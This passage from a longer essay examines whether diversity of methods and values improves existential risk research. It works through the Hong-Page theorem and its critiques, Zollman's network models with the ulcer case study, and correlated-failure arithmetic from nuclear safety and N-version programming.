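A commenter who knew the Cambridge centre's internal discussions objected that some unorthodox groups campaign harder than others, become the most visible dissenters, and crowd out quieter ones. The commenter said that a majority at the centre regularly rejected the views that outsiders thought typical of it. Futerman accepted the point, admitted to being one of the loud dissenters, and hoped that spreading control of funding would help. The objection matters because a field can look more varied when it has only gained a second dominant view.

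### The Hong-Page theorem

The claim that disagreement leads to discoveries is the easiest of the four reasons to test. Cremer and Kemp make a similar claim and support it with work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, whose 2004 theorem became known by the slogan "diversity trumps ability". Cremer and Kemp report that gains from diversity "trump gains from improving individual accuracy", but they don't list any of the many conditions the theorem needs.

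Hong and Page imagine people searching for the best solution to a problem. Each solver starts from some solution and either improves it or gets stuck. In a group, when one solver gets stuck, another tries to improve the result, and the group stops when nobody can. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with four solutions and three solvers, shown here with scores out of 100.

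| Starting solution | Solver A reaches | Solver B reaches | Solver C reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 75 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 75 | 68.75 | 68.75 |

Solver A has the best average, but two copies of A do no better than one because both get stuck at 50. A and B together always reach the top. For example, starting from 25, A moves to 50, B to 75 and A to 100.

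Romaniega uses the same example to argue that a group without the best solver cannot outperform it. This holds if success means reaching the top, since B and C together can never get from 75 to 100. But the theorem measures the average score, and on that measure the claim is false. B and C together reach 75 from each of the three lower solutions, so they average 81.25 and outperform A, the best solver.

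The general theorem concerns a large pool of solvers. Under its conditions, it is certain (in the mathematical sense of having probability one) that there are group sizes for which solvers drawn at random do better together than the same number of individually best solvers. The conditions are roughly these:

- Everyone scores solutions in the same way, no two solutions have the same score, and there is one best solution.
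- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- Every solver, including the best, sometimes gets stuck below the top.
- For every solution below the top, some solver in the pool can improve on it.
- One solver has a better average than all the others.
- The pool contains unlimited copies of each solver, and a solver gains nothing from a second attempt.

Given these assumptions, the proof is short. Every change raises the score and the number of solutions is finite, so a group that contains every type of solver must eventually reach the best solution. A large enough random group will almost certainly contain every type. The "best" group consists of copies of one person, so it sometimes gets stuck before reaching the best solution.

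Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which the best solvers were different individuals. They arranged 2,000 solutions in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had a heuristic, or search rule, of three step lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with steps of 2, 5 and 11 would look two places clockwise, move there if the value was higher, then try five places and eleven, and continue until no step led to a higher value. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes each solver as starting from the best solution the previous one had found.

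In the runs with groups of ten, random groups averaged about 94.5 out of 100 and groups of the ten best individuals about 92.6. The best individuals tended to have similar heuristics, so they got stuck in the same places. The difference is small, but the simulation is better evidence than the theorem, because the theorem compares a varied group with copies of one person.

### Thompson's critique and the replies

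In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was false as Hong and Page had stated it and trivial once corrected. They had not explicitly required every solution to have a different score, and Thompson constructed a case where a tie left the whole group doing no better than its best member. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but Thompson still thought it had "no mathematical interest and little content". Hong and Page had assumed that the best solver sometimes fails and that someone in the pool can always help, and most of the conclusion follows from these assumptions.

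Romaniega agrees and adds further objections. Under the same conditions, a large enough random group will always find the perfect solution and agree on it unanimously, which hardly ever happens in real groups. The theorem's assumptions also imply that a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would achieve no more on a hard problem than one, although real copies could divide up the work. Romaniega changes several assumptions, including the one about copies, and proves a similar theorem in which ability matters more than diversity. Romaniega still regards diversity as one important factor among others.

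Critics are right that the theorem is trivial, but it can still correct the common mistake of believing that the best team always consists of the best individuals. The example with solvers B and C shows that this belief can be wrong even in a tiny problem. The theorem can't show how often the belief is wrong in practice, because that depends on how often real groups meet the theorem's conditions.

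Thompson also attacked the simulation, arguing that its random groups did well because of randomness, not diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer defended Hong and Page in 2019, arguing that the variety in the random groups explained their success. Singer's reply seems right for this model, since a random draw that happened to produce ten identical solvers would have no advantage.

Patrick Grim and colleagues identified a more important limitation, also in 2019. In the original simulation, neighbouring solutions have unrelated values, which researchers call a rugged problem. Opening a combination lock is an extreme case, because a nearly correct combination works no better than a completely wrong one. Baking bread is much smoother, because moving the oven temperature closer to the best one usually improves the loaf. Grim and colleagues varied the ruggedness and found that the advantage of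 random groups depended on it. On smoother problems, a heuristic that works well on one version tends to work well on another, so the best performers have something more like real expertise, and groups of them can beat random groups.

*Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* (2023) gives much the same explanation. Random groups tend to be more varied than groups of experts if the problem is rugged enough and there are many possible heuristics. Their members try different approaches, and although many of these fail, the whole group is less likely to get stuck at once.

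Results are mixed for other kinds of task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) cites earlier findings that diversity matters more than ability when people estimate a quantity, but that ability tends to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. In its own simulations of groups choosing between two options, diversity mattered more under some conditions and ability under others.

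A different theorem applies when a group estimates a quantity. The squared error of the group's average guess equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses, which measures how spread out they are. If the true value is 10 and two people guess 6 and 16, their squared errors are 16 and 36, which average 26. The variance is 25, so the group's squared error is 1, which matches its average guess of 11. But more spread doesn't always help. If the second person guesses 30 instead, the variance rises to 144, but the average squared error rises to 208, and the group's guess of 18 is off by 8. Romaniega argues more generally that ability and diversity do not play symmetrical roles in this theorem. A field that wants better estimates of existential risk therefore has little reason to recruit people merely because their estimates are unusual.

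### Whether existential risk research meets the conditions

Some existential risk research nearly meets Hong and Page's assumptions. Suppose several teams are looking for a drug that stops a dangerous virus in human cells. They can test each candidate, everyone will recognise an improvement, and a biochemist may be able to continue where a computer modeller gets stuck. If small changes to a molecule have unpredictable effects, the problem is also rugged. The theorem and the simulation both give some reason to mix methods here.

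Forecasting an unprecedented catastrophe is very different because nobody can check which estimate is better. If one researcher puts the chance of extinction from engineered viruses at 1 in 30 and another takes a turn and changes it to 1 in 3,000, the group's answer may get worse, and the theorem no longer applies. This is a problem for the statement's argument because the sparse evidence that makes hedging prudent also makes it harder for a varied group to recognise which member is right.

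The statement's call for "more active engagement" across the community also needs care. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) describes simulated networks of problem-solvers who differed in ability or in knowledge. Mixing people with different abilities worked best over any period. When people differed in knowledge, grouping those who knew similar things worked better in the long run because it kept the whole network more varied. If the model is a good guide, climate scientists and AI researchers should meet sometimes but keep separate groups to develop their own ideas.

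### Methods and values

The theorem cannot support diversity of values, because it applies only when everyone scores solutions in the same way. Without a common score, people who take turns revising a solution may never settle on one. Suppose two officials take turns revising the safety rules for virus laboratories. One cares most about rapid cures and loosens the rules, and the other cares most about preventing accidents and tightens them. Each improves the rules by their own standards, so they could continue forever.

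So *Democratising Risk* cannot use the theorem quite as Cremer and Kemp want. They draw on work by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who used Hong and Page's results to argue that inclusive democracies make better decisions than a wise few. That argument may work when citizens want the same outcome and disagree about how to achieve it, but it doesn't settle what they should do when they disagree about which future is worth having, which is the disagreement Cremer and Kemp emphasise.

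*Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* explains that different concepts of diversity often come with different reasons for valuing it, and that people who ignore this can draw unjustified conclusions. A more varied set of search methods may help researchers find the truth, while giving a voice to everyone a disaster would affect may be a matter of fairness, even if it improves no one's predictions.

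Varied values might still help science indirectly. Someone who cares a great deal about equality may be more likely to ask whether a genetically enhanced elite could come to dominate everyone else, a danger that Cremer and Kemp mention. People who reject the field's picture of the future are also well placed to notice where its definitions assume that picture. This is plausible, but neither the paper nor the statement measures how much such people improve research on existential risk. Some of the benefit might also come from researchers stating their moral assumptions openly, an easier reform that Cremer and Kemp recommend.

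The case for varied values is stronger for deciding what to do. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to consider policies for reducing risk, because ordinary people would bear the consequences. A commenter objected that future generations cannot take part. In the debate over the 2023 statement, Halstead asked what a radical democrat would do if most voters rejected climate science. CSER avoids Halstead's problem in its statement by describing scientific methods and peer review as essential for identifying and measuring new threats, while holding that everyone must have a say in how society responds.

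Cremer and Kemp's proposal to separate the study of extinction from ethics fits this division well. Nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, so researchers who study only extinction can judge their work by roughly the same standard, whatever their other values. Researchers who study risks such as permanent stagnation lack a shared standard, because some people would not regard the outcome as a catastrophe.

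GCRI has tried to work across an ethical divide of this kind. Much of its research has taken a utilitarian view, but one of its associates, Andrea Owe, is an ecocentrist, who sees the flourishing of ecosystems as the ultimate aim. Owe has argued that humanity should eventually spread living ecosystems across the cosmos, which requires avoiding catastrophe first. When Owe and colleagues wrote together, they deliberately took no side between the two views and focused on reducing the risks that worried them all.

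People with different values can work together on a question as long as its answer doesn't depend on those values. A utilitarian and an ecocentrist could work together to estimate how a nuclear war would affect the world's harvests. They might find it much harder to agree on whether to spend a limited budget on food stores for human survivors or on protecting wild species.

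## How early agreement can hide the better answer

Hong and Page assumed that people can tell at once whether a new solution improves on the old one. Scientists often have to choose a line of research long before they can tell whether it is better than the alternatives, and their choice determines which evidence they will see. If they all choose the same line, they stop learning about the others. Some philosophers of science argue that a community can therefore agree too soon even when each member reasons well. Their usual example is the history of stomach ulcers.

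### The ulcer story as philosophers tell it

From the late nineteenth century, some researchers blamed peptic ulcers, which are open sores in the lining of the stomach or upper gut, on excess acid, and others blamed bacteria. Both theories had some evidence behind them. Antacids relieved patients' symptoms, and several researchers had seen spiral bacteria in the stomachs of people and animals.

In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, published a study of stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people. He found no bacteria and concluded that earlier sightings came from contamination. But Šešelja and Straßer explain in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that Palmer had used haematoxylin and eosin, a stain that shows tissue structure very well but these bacteria poorly. A silver stain would have shown them. For the next 30 years most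 researchers concentrated on acid. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, but he could not get his results published and was eventually fined.

In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren used a silver stain and saw bacteria in a human stomach. Many colleagues doubted the work he later published with Barry Marshall, so Marshall drank a solution of the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, fell ill, and recovered with antibiotics. Other researchers repeated the findings, and Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Frey and Šešelja, in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, put the success rate of antibiotic treatment at around 90 per cent and that of antacids below 30 per cent.

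The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in 2010 that nobody involved had behaved badly. Palmer's study was large and looked careful, so a scientist who read it had good reason to study acid. Zollman thought the problem was that too many scientists read and believed it at the same time.

### Zollman's model

Zollman tested this idea with a computer model that treats scientists like gamblers choosing between two slot machines. A gambler can learn how often a machine pays out only by playing it, but each turn on the machine that looks worse probably costs money. Every choice therefore trades off learning more about the machines (exploration) against playing the one that looks better (exploitation).

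1. There are two methods. Method A succeeds in 49.9 per cent of attempts and method B in 50 per cent, but nobody knows these figures.
2. Each scientist starts with a random opinion of each method.
3. In every round, each scientist makes 1,000 attempts with whichever method they currently think is better.
4. Scientists see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and revise their opinions of both methods.
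5. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checked whether everyone had settled on B.

Each scientist's opinion is a beta distribution, a curve showing how likely the scientist thinks each possible success rate is. Two numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape and work roughly like counts of past successes and failures. The scientist's best estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β). After seeing *s* successes in *n* attempts, the scientist adds *s* to α and *n* − *s* to β. Zollman drew the starting numbers from between 0 and 4, so a single round of results outweighs them.

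Suppose that Anna starts out favouring A and Ben starts out favouring B. Anna tries A and has 499 successes, exactly the expected number. Ben tries B and has only 480, which is unlucky, but a result this low or lower happens about one time in nine. They tell each other their results.

| | Estimate at the start | Estimate after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, method A | 3/4 = 0.750 | 502/1,004 = 0.500 |
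| Anna, method B | 1/4 = 0.250 | 481/1,004 = 0.479 |
| Ben, method A | 1/4 = 0.250 | 500/1,004 = 0.498 |
| Ben, method B | 3/4 = 0.750 | 483/1,004 = 0.481 |

Ben now thinks A is better and switches to it. From then on nobody tries B, so both estimates of B stay at about 0.48. The pair would return to B only if poor results pushed their estimates of A below 0.48, which becomes less likely every round as results for A accumulate around its true rate.

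Scientists can get stuck on a worse method without making a mistake in reasoning. If they overrate a method, they use it and further results correct them, but if they underrate it, they abandon it and get no further results that could change their minds.

### Sparse networks and stubborn scientists

Zollman compared three ways of connecting a group of scientists. In a ring, each scientist hears only from two neighbours. A wheel adds one person in the middle who exchanges results with everyone. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone else. The whole group settled on the better method most often in the ring, less often in the wheel, and least often in the complete network. Zollman also tried every possible network of up to six people and found that those with more connections did worse on average.

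In a complete network, an unlucky batch like Ben's reaches the whole group at once and may lead everyone to abandon B. In a ring, it reaches only two people, and the others continue to test B. If their results are better, the good news spreads around the ring, but slowly. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, had already found a trade-off in a simpler model between how reliably and how quickly a community reaches the right conclusion.

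Stubbornness has a similar effect. If Ben had started with α = 3,000 and β = 1,000, his first estimate of B would still have been 0.75, but the bad batch would have lowered it only to 3,480/5,000, or about 0.70. He would have gone on testing B. When Zollman drew the starting numbers from a range of 0 to several thousand, the order of the networks reversed. The complete network did best because its members were too stubborn to abandon a method early and had plenty of evidence to persuade them later.

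The ring did worst in these runs. Its scientists were stubborn and saw few results, so many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. Frey and Šešelja point out that this reversal depends on when Zollman ended the runs, and that with enough time stubborn groups in all three networks find the better method. The correction is fair, but a community with a deadline would also have to stop after a limited time.

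Zollman concluded that a community should aim for transient diversity, which lasts long enough to test rival approaches and then gives way to agreement. Pluralists such as Chang instead want to cultivate several approaches indefinitely.

### Other ways to keep rivals in play

*How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) reviews models in which other factors delay agreement. Groups of scientists with a mild confirmation bias, who give more weight to results that fit their beliefs, do better than groups without it. Groups split into two subgroups that moderately distrust each other's evidence can also do better. If a dominant group ignores a marginalised group's findings, the marginalised group tends to reach more accurate beliefs. The dominant group has less data, so it spends longer testing poor options, while the marginalised group learns from everyone's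 results. A company that reads published research but keeps its own results secret gains the same advantage.

Wu and O'Connor don't want to promote bias, injustice or secrecy for the sake of these benefits, and they warn that too much of most of these things can split a community permanently. They would prefer a community in which most researchers work on what looks best, a few work on the alternatives, and everyone shares their results. Funders could help to arrange this. The researchers wouldn't need to disagree, since they could all believe that acid causes ulcers and still agree that two laboratories should keep looking for bacteria.

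Each scientist would rather leave unpromising experiments to someone else. Wu and O'Connor describe a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which individuals explore less than would be best for the group, because they learn as much from a colleague's experiment as from their own.

Wu (2023), in *Better than Best*, found a way to preserve diversity that requires less of individuals. In Wu's model, as in the Hong-Page simulation, the problem is rugged. A solution consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, so there are more than a million combinations, and the value of each choice depends on several of the others. Scientists usually try to improve their own solution by changing one choice at a time, but every few rounds they can copy a colleague. In one community of 100, everyone copies the best solution they can see, while in the other, everyone copies a random colleague who is doing better than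 they are.

The second community took longer to agree but usually ended with a better solution. Suppose several teams have drug designs that score 40, 50 and 60 (the numbers are invented). Small changes could raise the 50 design to 90, but the 60 design can never get past 70. If every team copies the best design, they all end up at 70. If they copy any design better than their own, some of the teams at 40 will move to 50 and may reach 90 before the next round of copying. They need time between rounds to make those changes, and Wu's result was less reliable when scientists could copy one another in every round. In mixed communities, those who always copied the best did better early on and then benefited from what the others discovered, so copying any better design doesn't entirely remove the temptation to leave exploration to someone else.

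Combining several sources of diversity may help less than one would expect. Huang, in *Landscapes and Bandits*, built a model with both noisy results, as in Zollman's model, and a large space of solutions, as in Wu's. Some distrust between subgroups helped groups whose members searched in the same way more than groups whose members already searched in different ways.

All these models assume that scientists judge solutions by the same standard, which the critics of existential risk research would dispute. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, simulated scientists who could score the same approach differently. The ring still beat the complete network when standards were identical. When standards differed, groups did best if everyone communicated with everyone else and reported each new approach they tried, even those they rejected,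 because an approach useless to one scientist could be valuable to another. Under these conditions, groups with moderately different standards outperformed uniform ones.

However, Michelini and Osorio measured success by how well each scientist's final approach met that scientist's own standards. A community in which each scientist was happy with a different plan for containing a pandemic would score well but might still fail to contain the pandemic.

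### How far the results hold

The most important criticism of Zollman's result is that it holds only under a narrow range of conditions. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran Zollman's simpler model under different settings, at least 10,000 times for each. With ten scientists making 1,000 attempts a round, the ring's advantage over the complete network was below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The advantage disappeared once the better method's success rate reached 52.5 per cent.

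Larger groups also gained less from limiting communication. With 100 scientists and two methods that succeeded 50 and 50.1 per cent of the time, the ring found the better method in every run and the complete network did so in 99.12 per cent. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse networks help only when learning is hard, which happens when there are few researchers, little data, or methods that are almost equally good. A defender of Zollman could reasonably reply that existential risk research often has few researchers and little data. But the third condition weakens the case, because if two methods differ by one success in a thousand, a group that settles on the worse one loses very little. Early agreement matters most when a much better option has had a few unlucky trials. Zollman's simulations,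 which used large batches of trials and a tiny difference between methods, don't represent that situation well.

Even in hard cases, Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to respond to a shortage of data by hiding data. Scientists could instead keep testing both methods, or wait for a set amount of evidence before settling a question. In Kummerfeld and Zollman's model, the ring did better than the complete network when scientists tried the less promising option 5 per cent of the time, but worse when they tried it 35 per cent of the time. These remedies preserve diversity and let everyone see all the results, so they seem clearly better than cutting communication.

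Rosenstock and colleagues accept the more general claim that science needs transient diversity, which held in every model they examined. But in these models the claim is close to an assumption, because a group can't discover that B is better unless someone tries B. Real experiments sometimes test two theories at once, and Wu and O'Connor note that a community that can run such an experiment may need little diversity of practice.

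Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, changed the assumptions of Zollman's model rather than its parameter values. Their scientists have more success with the better theory as they develop it and less with the worse one, so every group eventually finds the right answer and the networks differ only in how long they take. The ring kept its advantage only if scientists switched theories as soon as the rival looked even slightly better. If they waited until it had looked better for ten rounds, or treated theories as equally good when their estimates differed by less than 0.1, the complete network did as well or better. Real scientists rarely switch theories so quickly, so this is a serious objection to the advice to communicate less. It isn't an objection to transient diversity, because patient scientists also keep working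 on rival theories for longer.

### A second look at the ulcer case

Historical work has since undermined the claim that Palmer's influential paper ended research on bacteria and ulcers. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched English-language journal articles on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's paper. Of the 162 articles they analysed, only 4 mention bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discusses the idea in any detail. Words containing "acid" appear in 145. Since almost no researchers were working on the bacterial theory, Palmer could hardly have persuaded them to drop it.

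The bacterial theory of ulcers may have declined for several other reasons. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not repeat their results. From the 1940s, surgeons had considerable success with an operation that cut the nerve controlling acid secretion. Ulcers became so common among soldiers in the Second World War that many doctors came to blame stress. The literature search omits work in other languages and relies on how a medical database labels its articles, but poor labelling alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

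Researchers also seem to have paid too little attention to one another's work. In 1940, Freedberg and Barron found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned that the kind of stain Palmer later used was unsuitable. Palmer cited their paper, but the warning had little effect. Šešelja and Straßer therefore conclude, contrary to Zollman, that information flowed too poorly among ulcer researchers.

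Frey and Šešelja reached a similar conclusion with their model. They kept only the runs that resembled the accepted history, in which scientists agreed on the wrong theory for less than a third of the time. This left 21,705 of about 310,000 ring runs but only 1,802 of about 310,000 complete-network runs, which suggests that very wide sharing was not the cause. But this calculation assumes that researchers pursued both theories until the 1950s, and the later search of the journals casts doubt on that too.

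Radomski and colleagues doubt that it will be easy to find another historical example to replace the ulcer case. Scientists have seldom abandoned a better theory entirely, and when they have, as with continental drift, dogmatism may explain it better than the rapid spread of a misleading result. More often, scientists split into camps and argue, which preserves a diversity of approaches.

The revised history still supports a warning, though a different one, that a field can have many theories and still neglect the right one. Ulcer researchers in the 1940s discussed acid, stress, diet, inherited weaknesses and combinations of these, but hardly anyone was looking for bacteria.

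### Experiments with people

Experiments with human groups give mixed results. Wu and O'Connor describe one by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016), in which teams of six developed imaginary technologies by building on earlier ones, and early choices could close off later possibilities. Teams whose members all saw every innovation failed to discover the most advanced technologies. Less connected teams were much more likely to discover them, because small subgroups followed different paths and later combined what they had found.

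Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012), by contrast, found that poorly connected groups generally did worse at solving problems. An earlier experiment by Mason and two other colleagues may help explain the difference. In that experiment, less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was difficult, which agrees with the simulation results of Rosenstock and colleagues.

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* reviews experiments and models and finds that most exceptions involve problems simple enough to solve by trial and error, or groups whose members have conflicting incentives. This is plausible, but it makes the principle harder to use, because people facing a new problem often don't know whether it is simple or whether their early choices will close off better ones. Small teams working on a task with a known score also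 differ greatly from a scientific field, whose members may argue for years about what counts as success.

### What carries over to existential risk

These models fit problems where people can try an option many times, see fairly soon whether it worked, and survive the failures. Some work on existential risk fits this description, such as testing thousands of antiviral compounds in cells or comparing several ways of detecting a new pathogen in sewage. The case for transient diversity is good here, especially if only a few laboratories are working on the problem and an early disappointing result could lead all of them to drop the same idea.

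The models fit much less well when one failure may be final. In Zollman's model, a scientist fails about 500 times in every round and carries on. If each attempt at an experiment with an engineered virus had a one in 1,000 chance of starting an unstoppable pandemic, a scientist who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of starting one (1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>). Wu and O'Connor make a related point about nuclear tests, which contaminate the land around them, and conclude that diversity of practice is not always worth promoting, even when people would learn from it. A community could still explore different ways of predicting whether the virus would spread, as long as nobody had to release it to find out.

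Time is another limit. If a round of research took a month, the 100 scientists in the complete network would take less than two years on average to agree on the better method, and those in the ring would take about 165 years. These figures are illustrative, not a forecast, but they show that a small gain in reliability can take too long when a deadline is near.

Researchers get almost no feedback on some questions, such as whether a damaged civilisation would recover. If they converge on one answer, they may have followed a respected colleague more than the evidence. Keeping other views alive would guard against this, but without new evidence the disagreement might never end. The community would then resemble Zollman's stubborn ring, which could not agree in the time available.

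When people abandon an approach, they stop collecting the evidence that could show they were wrong to do so. After 20 years, the lack of good results may look like proof that the approach never worked. This lesson of the model applies even without repeated trials. A field could reduce the danger fairly cheaply by recording why it dropped each approach and by paying someone to check, with a different method, any negative result that many others rely on. The method needs to be different because another study of 1,000 stomachs with Palmer's stain would probably have found no bacteria either.

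## When several methods protect against a shared error

Probability theory gives an exact reason for checking a result like Palmer's with a different method. If methods A and B both look for the same hazard, then

chance that both miss it = (chance that A misses it) × (chance that B misses it, given that A has)

Correlated failure is the tendency of several methods or safeguards to fail in the same circumstances. The protection a second method adds depends on how often it fails when the first has already failed, although people choosing a second method tend to ask how often it fails overall. If method B misses every hazard that method A misses, B adds no protection, even if it catches 99 per cent of all hazards.

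### How a shared cause limits protection

Suppose that three methods each miss 10 per cent of hazards. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same hazard only 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1<sup>3</sup>). Now suppose that a fifth of each method's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail together, such as a gap in a data set they all use. That cause alone lets 2 per cent of hazards through. If the remaining failures, 8 per cent for each method, are independent, they coincide about 0.05 per cent of the time (0.08<sup>3</sup>), so the total is about 2.05 per cent.

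| Number of methods | All miss, if failures are independent | All miss, if a fifth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |

Nuclear safety engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the share of failures that come from the common cause. They use it for back-up equipment. A power station may have three emergency pumps, but a flood could disable all of them. Risk assessments for nuclear plants now mostly use more detailed models, which allow for causes that disable only some of the pumps.

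With a beta of one fifth, adding methods that share the common cause cannot bring the figure below 2 per cent, even if they have no other failures. But a fourth method that missed 30 per cent of hazards, for unrelated reasons, would cut it from 2.05 to about 0.6 per cent. Another option is to improve an existing method, since one that missed only 2 per cent of hazards would do as well alone as the original three together.

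The same arithmetic applies to defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. A virus laboratory might rely on extractor fans, electronic door locks and leak alarms. If each fails one time in a thousand, independently of the others, all three should fail together one time in a billion. But if one in a thousand of each safeguard's failures came from a power cut that stopped all three, they would fail together about one time in a million.

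These calculations also assume that people act as soon as any one method detects a hazard. If they wait until two of three independent methods agree, they will miss 2.8 per cent of hazards instead of 0.1 per cent. But acting on every warning leads to more false alarms. If each method independently flags 5 per cent of harmless technologies as hazardous, about 14 per cent of them will be flagged by at least one of the three.

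### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers have tested the assumption of independence more directly than anyone in existential risk research. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs them side by side and uses the majority answer. This should make the system very reliable if the teams' mistakes are independent. By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of programs to control wing flaps on the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. If the two railway programs gave different outputs, the signals turned red.

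For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write their own version of the same program. Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million randomly generated cases and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

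The individual programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times in the million. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed. The total was about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

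Using students from two universities did not prevent shared mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, every fault that programs had in common appeared at both universities. Four students compared angles by comparing their cosines, which is correct in pure mathematics. But the cosines of small angles are nearly equal (1 for 0° and 0.9998 for 1°), so a computer working to limited precision can treat different angles as the same. Even the student with the most experience with this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as others.

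Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. The experiment does have limits, since most of the students had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Extra versions could still have helped, because at most eight programs failed together and a vote among all 27 would have given the right answer every time. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version systems may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures implies, and that people should not yet trust lives to them.

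### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

The success of back-up hardware encouraged people to expect the same of software. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that hardware often fails because parts wear out, whereas software fails because of mistakes in its design. Two pumps rarely wear out at the same moment. Scientific approaches are more like software in this respect, because laboratories that use the same false assumption share the error from the start.

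Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a mathematical account of shared failures. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a task. For each input, some proportion of these programs would fail. Call this proportion the input's difficulty, θ. If two teams work separately, the chance that both of their programs fail on that input is θ × θ. Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

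average of θ<sup>2</sup> = (average of θ)<sup>2</sup> + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. The programs would fail independently only if it were zero, meaning that every input was equally difficult. In practice some inputs are harder than others, so programs tend to fail together even if the teams never met and had no teachers in common.

Suppose that each hazard in the hardest fifth is missed by half of all methods, and that no method ever misses the rest. Each method then misses 10 per cent of hazards on average, as before. Two methods both miss 5 per cent and three all miss 2.5 per cent, compared with 1 and 0.1 per cent under independence. But each further method halves the share missed by all of them, whereas in the beta-factor example it stays near 2 per cent. More teams using the same approach will therefore eventually catch a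 hazard that is merely hard for that approach to see, but only a different approach can catch one that is completely invisible to it.

In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and the chance that both fail is

(average of θ<sub>A</sub>) × (average of θ<sub>B</sub>) + covariance of θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>

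The covariance is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then fails together less often than two independent methods would. Suppose a method based on historical trends misses half of the 20 per cent of hazards that arrive most suddenly, and a method based on sudden triggers misses half of the 20 per cent that build up most slowly. Each misses 10 per cent of hazards overall, but they never miss the same one. Real methods won't divide hazards so neatly. The theorem shows that deliberately different methods can do better than independent ones, but it doesn't show that any particular pair will.

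This is the best theoretical reason for wanting a diversity of approaches and not just many separate teams. It also means somebody has to work out where each approach is weak. Knight and Leveson make a similar recommendation. Hardware designers look for ways in which several parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the designs differ. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap that people are again experimenting with many versions of the same program. But if a single model writes them all, they may have much the same weaknesses.

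Testing can reveal some shared weaknesses, but it can't show that joint failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence where software has to be almost perfect. If two programs fail together once every billion hours on average, engineers would have to run them for an average of about 114,000 years to see one joint failure. People who work on existential risk are in a worse position because they can't safely run most of the tests even once. They usually have to judge whether two methods will fail together by examining how the methods work.

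### When a safety argument may be wrong

Bostrom's warning about hidden flaws in risk estimates draws on Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument in a safety report, so that ¬A means the argument is flawed. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

A safety report estimates only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this estimate is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound adds about 10<sup>−9</sup> to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> = 10<sup>−6</sup>. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

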